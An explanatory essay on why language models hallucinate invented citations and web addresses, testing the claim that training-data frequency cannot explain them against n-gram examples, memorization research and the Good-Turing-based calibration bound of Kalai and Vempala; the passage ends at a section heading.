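# Can training-data frequency alone explain why a language model invents evidence for a false claim?

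## The argument, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which their developers train on very large amounts of text. Their answers are often right, but they can also make plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One kind is the invented source, a reference or web address that never existed.

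In a fictional exchange, a user asks a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot says it is. When the user asks for proof, the chatbot cites Halvorsen and Pike (1987), "Naked-Eye Landmarks at Lunar Distance", in a *Journal of Space Perception*, and gives a web address for the article. It adds that nine of the twelve astronauts who walked on the Moon picked out the wall. Neither the study nor the journal exists, and the web address doesn't work.

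The first falsehood, that the wall is visible from the Moon, is easy to explain. It is a popular error that many web pages repeat, and a model trained on those pages can pick it up. The invented study is harder to explain because no page contains it. One argument starts from this difference and concludes that the frequencies of the training text cannot explain invented evidence. The version below is a reconstruction and has no single author.

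1. A model governed by frequency alone repeats what its training text contains, and favours what the text contains most often.
2. The invented item (the study, the figure, the web address) occurs nowhere in that text.
3. So frequency did not produce the invented item.
4. Invented items support the claim at issue instead of falling at random. So something that favours the claim produced them.

The argument is appealing partly because its proponents accept that frequency explains many errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, supports this by formalizing one such explanation. When one association is much more frequent than another in the training text, a model can produce the frequent one even where the user's wording supports a different answer. The argument's proponents deny only that this kind of explanation also covers cases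 where a model cites a study that doesn't exist.

The argument also gives a reason to doubt that the study is a product of chance. A random slip could explain why the model produces something new, but hardly why it suits the request so well. A user who asks for proof about the wall does not typically get a fictitious paper on soil chemistry, or one in which all twelve astronauts looked for the wall and failed to find it. Real cases show the same aptness. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. They got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. The titles, which included "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", would still suit a computer scientist. But these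 inventions were apt even though nobody in that exchange had made a false claim that needed defending, which is a first reason for caution about the fourth step.

The argument has two conclusions, that frequency did not produce the invented evidence and that something favouring the claim did. The first can be true without the second. Even if frequency cannot account for Halvorsen and Pike, the cause might be the wording of the request, which asked for proof rather than for evidence either way. It might also be a tendency to complete a reference once its first few words are written, or later training that rewarded full answers over short ones. None of these is a bias towards the claim that the wall is visible. An intention to deceive is another possible cause, but it would need its own evidence.

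The positive conclusion can also hold without the negative one. If, in ordinary writing, a claim followed by the words "studies show" is usually followed by support for the claim, then a frequency does favour the claim. Whether the frequency explanation still holds depends on whether "frequency" means how often a whole statement occurs or how often one piece of text follows another.

### Building an answer one token at a time

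The first step of the argument is that a language model repeats its training data. Judging whether this is accurate requires knowing how a model produces text.

A standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while rarer words and words in other languages are split into several. For example, the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens. Unusual surnames and web addresses are also split, so a model can write a name that never appeared in its training text by combining tokens that did.

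The next-token distribution is the list of probabilities for all possible next tokens. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, say "all", and appends it to the text. It then feeds the longer text back into the model and gets a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

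A language model answers questions by the same procedure. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker that an answer should follow, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the training text, in which answers very often follow questions. Similarly, a request for proof makes the opening of a citation likely, a surname makes a second surname or a year likely, and a title makes the name of a journal likely. At each step, the model computes its probabilities from all the text so far, including its own output. No step checks the finished citation against a list of real ones.

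The simplest way to pick the token is greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines as always taking the most probable one. The alternative is sampling, in which the program picks a token at random, and each token's chance of being picked equals its probability. Greedy decoding would continue the example with "all the" every time, while sampling would do so about one time in three.

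Sampling explains why a model can invent different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. We would expect this spread if the model were sampling from a distribution in which no date is much more likely than the others. Randomness is not what makes the answers false, though, because greedy decoding would return a single date that would also be wrong unless the correct one happened to be the most likely.

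### What training changes

The probabilities come from a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values in two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network works through the training text and at each position predicts the next token. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and shifts the weights so as to make that token more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the log loss, averaged over all N tokens:

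loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | tokens 1 to *i* − 1)

If the next token in the text is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, that token contributes −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, compared with about 4.6 if the model had given it a probability of only 0.01.

Frequency affects the model through this formula. Suppose a passage continues one way in 70 cases out of 100 and another way in the other 30. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities toward the proportions in the text, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this as the most basic reason for hallucination: training aims at plausible continuations, and a fluent, confident reply is still the most likely one even when the model lacks the answer.

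The formula also counts against the repeating machine of the first step. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that reproduces training documents chosen at random. If the documents contained no errors, neither would its output. But it would fail at the pretraining task, which is to estimate how probable any piece of text is, including text outside the training set. It gives probability zero to every continuation it has not stored, and −log 0 is infinite, so a single new sentence makes its log loss infinite. A well-pretrained model has to spread some probability over sentences that nobody has written yet, only some of which are true.

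Modern language models calculate probabilities in a less transparent way than counting. An older design, the n-gram model, computes them from counts of short word sequences. Vassar's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, contrasts it with today's models, which learn by practising guessing the next word. This practice lets them apply what they learn about one word to others that appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "difficult" and "hard", which both appear near "decision" and "steep hill", so a learner can infer that they mean much the same. A sentence about a difficult climb can then get a reasonable probability even if the training text only described hard ones.

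Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper does. The second stage, post-training, trains it to answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Developers usually then train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better, or on automatic rewards, such as a reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly. Post-training changes the weights again, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* lists it as a separate cause of hallucination because the answer people like to hear is not always true.

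A commercial chatbot is therefore never the product of pretraining frequencies alone. Frequency could still explain the sources it invents, provided the base model would already produce them. Kalai and colleagues argue that we should expect base models to produce errors even when the training text contains none.

### Weights and web search

A language model is unlikely to store all of its training text, because the text is so large relative to the model. Jurafsky and Martin mention Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (essentially the weights). Its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter. Amr Awadallah, the head of the AI company Vectara, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that developers train models on orders of magnitude more data than the models can hold, which makes compression inevitable.

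Models compress their training text unevenly. They reproduce some passages word for word, mostly those that occur many times in the training text, such as famous speeches and standard software licences. They also reproduce many real references and web addresses. The model still generates this text token by token, with the same procedure that produced Halvorsen and Pike, and a reader can't tell from the form of the output whether the model has reproduced it or invented it.

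Searching a library catalogue for a missing book returns an empty result, but a language model always produces some token because its next-token probabilities add up to one. It can reply "I don't know" only by generating those words, which must be more probable at that point than the opening of an answer. Researchers call such a reply an abstention, and whether a model abstains depends on its training and on the preceding text.

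A chatbot with a search tool can send a query to a search engine, and the system then adds the results to the text from which the model continues. The model's weights stay the same. As Jurafsky and Martin note about prompts in general, only the context and the network activity it triggers change. The effect can still be large. In *PhantomBench*, a study of how models respond to terms that do not exist, Jung and Gonen (2026) observed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms that do bring up a few pages, and in languages other than English. They also note that privacy or safety may rule out live search in settings such as health care and national security.

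Search-based answers can also be wrong because they repeat a false claim from a real web page. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers as fact. The four-step argument does not cover errors of this kind, because it applies to answers that come from the model's weights.

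### Made-up history that a model rejects

If an item's absence from the training text makes it hard to explain why a model invents the item, it should also make it hard to explain why a model rejects it. *Two very different experiences with ChatGPT*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an encounter with this problem in an early version of the chatbot.

In the first conversation, the user asked ChatGPT whether the native people of Cuba were angry or indifferent when the Vikings landed there. ChatGPT replied that there was no evidence of any such landing, and that the Vikings had explored parts of Europe and North America, such as Greenland and present-day Canada. The user then asked what, in that case, explained the "Anti-Viking Discrimination Reform Act" in the Cuban constitution. ChatGPT rejected that premise too.

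In the second conversation, the user asked about "Nash's newsvendor impossibility theorem", which the user had made up. John Nash was a game theorist, and the newsvendor problem is a textbook exercise about how much perishable stock to order before demand is known. ChatGPT explained the theorem, worked out its consequences for a market with few sellers, and said it came from "The Bargaining Problem", a 1955 paper in the journal *Econometrica*. That paper is real, but Nash published it in 1950 and it contains no such theorem. When asked who had noticed the parallel with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, ChatGPT named the economist Herbert Simon and a "Lloyd Shapoor". A commenter guessed that the second name was a blend of Lloyd Shapley and V. K. Kapoor. When the user finally wrote that a friend had made the theorem up, ChatGPT replied that the friend was wrong.

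The user asked why it was so hard to get a made-up story out of ChatGPT in the first case and so easy in the second. As far as anyone could tell, neither the Cuban landing nor the theorem was in the training text. One commenter suggested that the people who rate answers during post-training would spot a false story about Vikings more readily than a false theorem. The user objected that people could invent endless stories like this, none of which would have come up in training. Another commenter thought the history was easier to rule out with simple facts, such as two things having been in different places. An example in the thread fits this explanation. When asked why Merovingian aristocrats were ostracised from Nova Scotia, ChatGPT answered that the Merovingians were a Frankish dynasty of the fifth to eighth centuries and that Nova Scotia dates from the seventeenth.

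In another exchange from the thread, a user asked why the East German army took no part in the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. This was a real event, and the explanation is on Wikipedia: Brezhnev called off East German participation at short notice. ChatGPT gave a muddled answer that missed this. So absence from the training text did not always lead to invention, and ChatGPT could miss the correct answer even when it was on a very prominent website.

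These are single conversations with an old system, and they show only that both reactions occur. Simon Willison, a software developer, also saw both when he gave ChatGPT a series of fake web addresses. It made up contents for the realistic-looking ones and refused when the address looked unlikely to exist.

Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a public collection of over two trillion tokens. They then asked six widely used models of modest size about these terms and counted every reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. The average rate was 16.2% when they asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. On a subset of the terms, the rates for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 3% and 35%. Most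 of these models were not trained on Dolma, so some may have seen a few of the terms in training. That could not produce the gap between the two rates, because both questions used the same terms.

The models also varied widely, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, though some of the most cautious ones also abstained more often on things that do exist.

This is awkward for the four-step argument. Its first three steps imply that frequency did not produce ChatGPT's denial about the "Anti-Viking Discrimination Reform Act" either, since a model that only repeats its training data would have had no such denial to repeat. The denials are also no more random than the inventions, because they contradict what the user has just assumed. If something in the model makes it more likely to support the claim at issue, it operates only some of the time, and a proper account has to explain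 when.

Such an account relies partly on a signal for unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies patterns of internal activity that mark a name as known or unknown in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The researchers then artificially strengthened these patterns in the chat version. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, while strengthening the "known" pattern made it refuse slightly less often than before. A model can evidently react to a name as new without a training example that labels that name as fictitious.

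That cannot fully explain the two conversations, though. Vikings and Cuba are familiar names, and so are Nash and the newsvendor problem, so a check on the names alone would have let both questions through. The phrasing doesn't separate them either, since one question assumed the landing and the other assumed the theorem. The difference probably lies in how much has been written about each combination, since a great deal of text covers where the Vikings went and hardly any covers which theorems John Nash did not prove.

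## What "training-data frequency" can mean

Whether a model governed by frequency alone repeats its training text, as step 1 of the argument claims, depends on what "frequency" counts.

Training-data frequency can mean statement frequency, which is how often a complete claim, reference or web address occurs in the training text. The claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon occurs often, while the citation of Halvorsen and Pike never occurs.

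Training-data frequency can also mean conditional frequency, which is how often one piece of text follows another, such as how often "of" follows "Journal" or a year in brackets follows a pair of surnames. Each part of the Halvorsen and Pike citation can commonly follow the part before it even though the whole citation never occurs in the training data.

In a looser sense, "frequency" means everything a language model has learned from its training text. This is the model's learned distribution, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token after any given text. These probabilities depend on the model's architecture, size and training procedure as well as the training text, so two models can learn different distributions from the same text.

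Step 1 is true of statement frequency almost by definition, because a model that had just a list of complete addresses and their counts could only return an address from the list. The step is false of conditional frequency, as a small example shows.

### An invented address from four real ones

Suppose the whole training text consists of four web addresses, each of which occurs once:

- dailynews/health/2019/vaccine-trial
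- dailynews/health/2020/vaccine-trial
- dailynews/economy/2019/wage-study
- citypost/health/2019/wage-study

Each address has four parts: a newspaper, a section, a year and an article. Now take a model that only counts which part follows which. Three of the four addresses begin with dailynews, so the model starts with dailynews with a probability of 3/4. The next part after dailynews is health in two cases out of three. After health it is 2019 in two cases out of three, and after 2019 it is wage-study in two cases out of three. The probability of the whole address is the product:

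3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

The result is dailynews/health/2019/wage-study, which is not in the corpus. The model can produce eight addresses in total:

| Address | Calculation | Probability | In the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dailynews/health/2019/wage-study | 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 | 2/9 | No |
| dailynews/health/2020/vaccine-trial | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1 | 1/6 | Yes |
| dailynews/economy/2019/wage-study | 3/4 × 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 | 1/6 | Yes |
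| dailynews/health/2019/vaccine-trial | 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 | 1/9 | Yes |
| citypost/health/2019/wage-study | 1/4 × 1 × 2/3 × 2/3 | 1/9 | Yes |
| dailynews/economy/2019/vaccine-trial | 3/4 × 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 | 1/12 | No |
| citypost/health/2020/vaccine-trial | 1/4 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 | 1/12 | No |
| citypost/health/2019/vaccine-trial | 1/4 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/3 | 1/18 | No |

The most likely address is an invented one. Greedy decoding produces it every time, so the invention doesn't depend on chance. With sampling, the model produces one of the four invented addresses in 4/9 of attempts.

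The invented address is more typical of the corpus than any real address in it because it takes the common transition at every point, while each real address contains one unusual transition. One real address starts with citypost, one goes from dailynews to economy, one goes from health to 2020, and one goes from 2019 to vaccine-trial.

Step 1 therefore fails for conditional frequency, and step 3 no longer follows from step 2. The address never occurs in the training text, but the frequencies of that text still produced it. The model contains nothing else that could have produced it. It has no preference for wage studies, and no user has asked it for one.

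The example depends on how far back the model looks. A model that counts what follows each pair of parts gives invented addresses only 1/4 of the probability, and one that counts what follows the whole address so far gives them none. A defender of step 1 could say that a better counting model is a copying machine after all.

But this only works while the text so far matches something in the corpus. Suppose a user supplies the opening citypost/health/2020, which no address in the corpus has, so the model with the longest memory has no count for it. One standard remedy is the ∞-gram model, which *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses to measure memorization. It starts with the longest possible context and shortens it until the count is no longer zero. Here it would drop citypost, find health/2020 in the corpus, and continue with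 vaccine-trial with a probability of 1, producing an address that doesn't exist. Conversations with a chatbot rarely appear word for word in its training text, so a counting model used as a chatbot would often fall back on shorter contexts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the same kind of model on real data. Each statement combined an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. Each model counted transitions in 10,000 true statements, then used the same product formula as the four-address example to generate 10,000 statements of its own. Between about 0% and 50% of the output was false, depending on how many of the training facts occurred only once. Miao and Kearns also found that models with longer contexts memorize better and generate fewer false statements.

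They then changed the counts directly. They picked 312 of the 5,000 training statements, about 6%, and added one to the count of every transition in them. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements. Since only the counts changed, the experiment is good evidence that conditional frequencies cause this kind of invention.

An address that is missing from the training text may still exist. The Daily News might have run the wage study in its health section in 2019, in which case the model would have produced the address of a real page it had never seen. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied the same possibility in science. They trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and counted a discovery when the output exactly matched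 a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. In their theory, discoveries and hallucinations both come from the probability that a model gives to statements it has not seen. If the plausible candidates each have an even chance of being true, the model should make one discovery per hallucination. So an item's absence from the training text doesn't show that the item is false or that the text played no part in producing it.

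### The reply that language models are not counting tables

A defender of the argument can answer that ChatGPT is a neural network, not a table of counts. It represents similar words in similar ways, so it can handle combinations for which no count exists. Whatever a table would do, "frequency alone" is still a false description of the models people use.

A language model's errors depend on its design as well as on the frequencies in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) illustrates this with a trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it can't match "her mind" to one and "his mind" to the other. Across the two openings it must be wrong at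 least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model with a longer context can get both right from the same text.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala note that modern language models produce plausible falsehoods more often than trigram models do, even though developers train both on similar data with similar objectives. The training text alone therefore can't explain the difference.

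The order of the training text also affects a model's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained five copies of a small model on the same children's stories and changed only the order of the stories. The copies made different predictions even though all five saw identical frequencies, and the differences were larger after phrases that were rare in the stories.

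Some invented references also look like the output of a network that generalizes from one word to related ones. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, includes a category of false titles that replace a key technical term in the real title with a related but incorrect one. A table of counts does not record that two terms are related, so it would make the swap only if the new term followed the same words somewhere in the corpus.

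So the reply supports one claim, that the counts in the training text do not by themselves determine a language model's output. A full explanation of why ChatGPT produced a particular false reference would have to include the network and its training as well as the text.

It is not a good defense of step 1, though, because step 1 is about a model governed by frequency alone, and a counting table is the clearest example of such a model. If the table is too unrealistic to be evidence against step 1, then we can't use step 1 to draw conclusions about ChatGPT either.

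The reply also changes the reason for rejecting the frequency explanation, from the invented item's absence from the training text to neural networks' ability to generalize. But networks also generalize when they write a true sentence, or merely a grammatical one, that nobody has written before. If generalization means that frequency can't explain invented evidence, then frequency can't explain most of what a language model writes either, and invented evidence is no longer a special case. A network's ability to treat "difficult" and "hard" as similar also doesn't favour the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so Step 4 would need separate support.

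People who defend the frequency explanation can make the opposite mistake of defining "frequency" too broadly. If it means the whole learned distribution, then everything a base model writes comes from frequency by definition, including any bias towards the user's claim. No result could then count against the explanation, so it explains nothing. To make it useful, its defenders must specify particular conditional frequencies and predict what happens when they change, as Miao and Kearns did with their 312 statements.

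### Between copying and recombining

If large models behaved like the copying machine of step 1, the four-address example would be a curiosity. Research on memorization is fairly consistent about where they fall.

The most basic constraint on how much a model can memorize is its capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and separated what each model retained about its specific training data from what it had learned about the patterns behind the data. Models in the GPT family could hold about 3.6 bits of specific information per parameter. As the training set grew, the models memorized until they reached this capacity, then memorized less and began to generalize.

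At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each token of its training text. An arbitrary seven-digit article number takes about 23 bits to store. The 3.6-bit figure may not carry over exactly, because Llama 3.1 405B is far larger than any model that Morris and colleagues trained, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for the model to store every such number it had read.

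*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports on copying in text diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, not necessarily from left to right. Early in training, small diffusion models got better at predicting text they had not seen. Later they began to reproduce their training text exactly or almost exactly. The time before this copying began grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

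The models of Morris and colleagues memorize first and generalize afterwards, while the diffusion models do the reverse. These results are compatible because Morris and colleagues compared training sets of different sizes, whereas the diffusion experiment followed individual models through training. Both studies found that more text makes copying less likely for a model of a given size.

Copying occurs mostly in certain kinds of text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) measures it by comparing a passage's probability after its original lead-in with its overall probability. A ratio close to 1 means the lead-in makes little difference and the passage is simply likely text. A high ratio suggests the lead-in has triggered a stored sequence. Passages with low ratios mostly read like ordinary English, such as a page of dialogue from a novel.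 Those with high ratios tend to include web addresses, heavy formatting, niche topics, and company terms and conditions that appear word for word on several sites.

The same split appears in bibliographic references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats accurate recall and fabrication as opposite outcomes of a single learning process, determined by how often an item appears in the training text. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 reproduced computer science references almost verbatim once a paper had more than about 1,000 citations. Step 1 therefore reasonably describes what real models do with famous papers, where statement frequency is high and the model copies. For everything else, the model has to rely on transitions and similarities.

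To see how closely real models follow conditional frequencies in those other cases, Nguyen tried to match a network's predictions with simple rules based on counts in its training text. Each rule uses up to seven of the preceding tokens, and can keep a token, leave it out, or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows exactly those words, and another counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". The best rule had the same top prediction as the network for 79% of tokens in the children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia.

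These figures overstate how well the rules match the network, because Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing what the network predicted. A single fixed rule that always used the longest match of up to seven tokens agreed with the network only 57% of the time on the stories. He also points out that the rules describe predictions without explaining them, and that the best current models go well beyond such rules, for instance when writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

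*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found a similar tendency towards counting when networks had to learn an artificial language from examples in the prompt. Their predictions were closer to those of a model that counts three-token sequences in the prompt than to the language's true probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance was 0.21 from the counting model and 0.36 from the true probabilities.

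The most direct evidence about hallucinations comes from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025), which examines associations between pieces of text that need not be next to each other. One of its prompts describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model OLMo 7B tends to continue with Elton John, who was born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King", which doesn't help identify the singer, makes Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for that film and his name occurs together with its title in the training text.

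To test this at a larger scale, Sun and colleagues searched each prompt for the fragment that most reliably triggered a given false output. They then put the fragment in new prompts and measured how often the model produced the same falsehood. OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, is public, so they could also count how often the false output appears after the fragment in documents that contain the fragment. The two measures had a correlation of 0.72. The falsehoods came from several areas, including scientific references and the names of software packages.

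A correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, roughly what we would expect if conditional frequency matters a great deal but the rest of the learned distribution matters too. The correlation comes from one fairly small model and from fragments the researchers had selected for their strong effect, so it may be lower for hallucinations in general.

Invented references show the same recombination. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found real journals and conferences paired with titles they never published, and surnames from the right field combined into false author lists. Some titles were close paraphrases of real ones. Each part of a reference looked correct on its own, and only the combination was false. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at the AI conference NeurIPS,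 describes one whose online archive identifier is valid but belongs to a paper with different authors and a different title. Halvorsen and Pike (1987) fits the pattern, with its plausible surnames, year and journal.

Step 2 of the argument is therefore true of the whole item but usually false of its parts, and sometimes false even of a complete name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) looked at packages that models invent for the programming language Rust. Among the invented packages that came up more than ten times, 38.9% had names that clearly belonged to something real outside Rust, such as "queryparser" from the Python ecosystem or "winuser" from Windows.

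### Why web addresses are easy to begin and hard to complete

Web addresses are especially prone to this kind of error, and users of discussion forums have offered a simple explanation. Addresses have a regular format, so a model can start one with confidence, but the details at the end are hard to memorize. Once it has started, the model tends to guess the rest, because a guessed address is more typical of the training text than one that breaks off after the first few characters.

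This can be described with conditional frequencies. After "Link:", the opening of an address is close to certain, and the name of a well-known site is fairly predictable from the topic. The last part may have thousands of possible continuations, none of them likely, but the model still has to pick one. A model could decline to give an address before the first character, where "I don't have a link" is a normal thing to write, but that sentence is extremely rare in the middle of an address. The four-address model is an extreme case because no address in its corpus ends after the year, so it gives stopping there a probability of zero.

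Code-writing models often produce the pattern of a real beginning and an invented end when they name packages in the programming language Go. A Go package's name is usually a web address, often on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that the models mostly chose sites that do host Go packages, but more than half of their GitHub addresses led to repositories that don't exist.

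A LessWrong thread, *why is o1 so deceptive*, discusses a similar case in which OpenAI's o1 gave a user a link to a brownie recipe on Sally's Baking Addiction. The site is real and has many brownie recipes, but that exact page may not exist. One commenter said o1's lack of web access was irrelevant, because language models can reproduce a great many real addresses without it. The same model may therefore give a correct address for a popular page and invent one for an obscure page on the same site.

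Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the address of a research paper on the archive arXiv and asked for a summary. GPT-4o described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", one of the best known in machine learning. Fragments of the address, including the digits 141, triggered this answer. When the researchers kept these fragments and replaced the rest of the prompt with random text, GPT-4o still named "Adam". The arXiv numbers of papers from the last three months of 2014, including "Adam", begin with 141. GPT-4o matched a real paper to the wrong address rather than inventing a paper, but the mechanism is the same. It had a strong association with the start of the number and apparently a weak one, or none, with the digits that identify the requested paper.

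The claim that an address offers no place to stop is harder to test, but two findings about references fit it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* required GPT-4.1 to return its references in a fixed data format without explanations, which effectively removed the option of answering "I don't know". The paper notes that such constraints encourage plausible entries for nonexistent works. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* looked at DOIs, the permanent identifiers that many journals give to their articles. Like addresses, DOIs have a regular format and arbitrary details, and the models sometimes invented them. Unlike the end of an address, a DOI is an optional field in a reference, and under one of the five prompting conditions the models frequently left it out or wrote "n/a".

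## Why a model fills in facts it has rarely or never seen

Step 3 of the argument infers that frequency did not produce an item because the item occurs nowhere in the training text. The four-address model is a counterexample, but a critic could dismiss it as a toy. A more general objection comes from statistics. The counts of what a text contains also indicate how much is missing from it, and a model that predicts text well has to assign some probability to what is missing.

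### Estimating what is missing

Suppose a reader goes through old newspapers and notes the first 1,000 mentions of somebody's birthday. Famous people come up repeatedly, while 200 people come up only once. We want to know how likely the next mention is to be of somebody not yet on the list.

The probability that the next mention is of someone new is about equal to the share of mentions that are singletons, which here is 200/1,000, or 0.2. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Each of the 200 singletons is of a person who appears in none of the other 999 mentions, so 200 of the 1,000 mentions would have been new to someone who had read all the others. The next mention is in nearly the same position relative to the 1,000 before it.

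The estimate works for any distribution as long as the observations are independent draws from it, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. It gives a single total for everyone not on the list, but doesn't show who they are or when they were born.

This is a problem for step 3 even if "frequency" means statement frequency. A list of complete statements and their counts contains no unseen statements, but the counts determine roughly how much probability a good predictor should give them. Conditional frequencies can then supply their content, as they did with the web addresses. The copying machine of step 1 gives unseen statements no probability, so it doesn't use all the information in the frequencies.

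### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala use the Good-Turing estimate to derive a lower bound on hallucination. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that has not seen this fact cannot infer it. The theorem does not cover facts such as which of two numbers is larger, which a model can learn to work out without having seen that pair.

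The simplest version of the theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- Every statement in the training text is true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. In symbols, |F| ≤ e^(−s) × |H|, where F is the set of facts, H is the set of possible hallucinations, and s is large.
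- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of turning up. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

The theorem also needs a definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source of the training text. The definition applies to whole pieces of information because calibration on single tokens is too easy to achieve. Even old trigram models, which mostly generate gibberish, are calibrated on single tokens.

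With probability at least 1 − δ, any model trained on n such documents then satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents, a fifth of which contain singletons. Its miscalibration is 0.05, there are a million falsehoods for every truth, and δ is 0.01, which gives 99% confidence. The last two terms are then about 0.0003 and 0.006, so at least 14% of the statements the model generates are false. With only 1,000 documents, the last term would be almost 0.2, and the theorem would guarantee practically nothing.

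The argument for the bound starts from the Good-Turing estimate that true statements the model has not seen make up about 0.2 of what the source would produce next. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements a total probability of about 0.2. It can't give this probability only to the true ones, because by assumption nothing in the training text distinguishes them from the false ones. Since nearly all unseen statements are false, nearly all of the 0.2 goes to falsehoods.

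A copying machine avoids this only by being badly calibrated. It gives probability zero to statements that should get 0.2, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2 and the bound drops to zero. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated procedure that almost exactly meets the bound, so no better general bound is possible. The procedure usually repeats a memorized fact but, with probability equal to the singleton rate, picks an unseen statement at random.

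The right goal for a model depends on its use. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", whether or not the resulting sentence is true. But if the same model generates whole sentences about people's lunches, most of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala imagine a case where half of all posts about people's lunches occur only once. A calibrated model would then be wrong in about half of the posts it generates.

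### Judging whether text is valid

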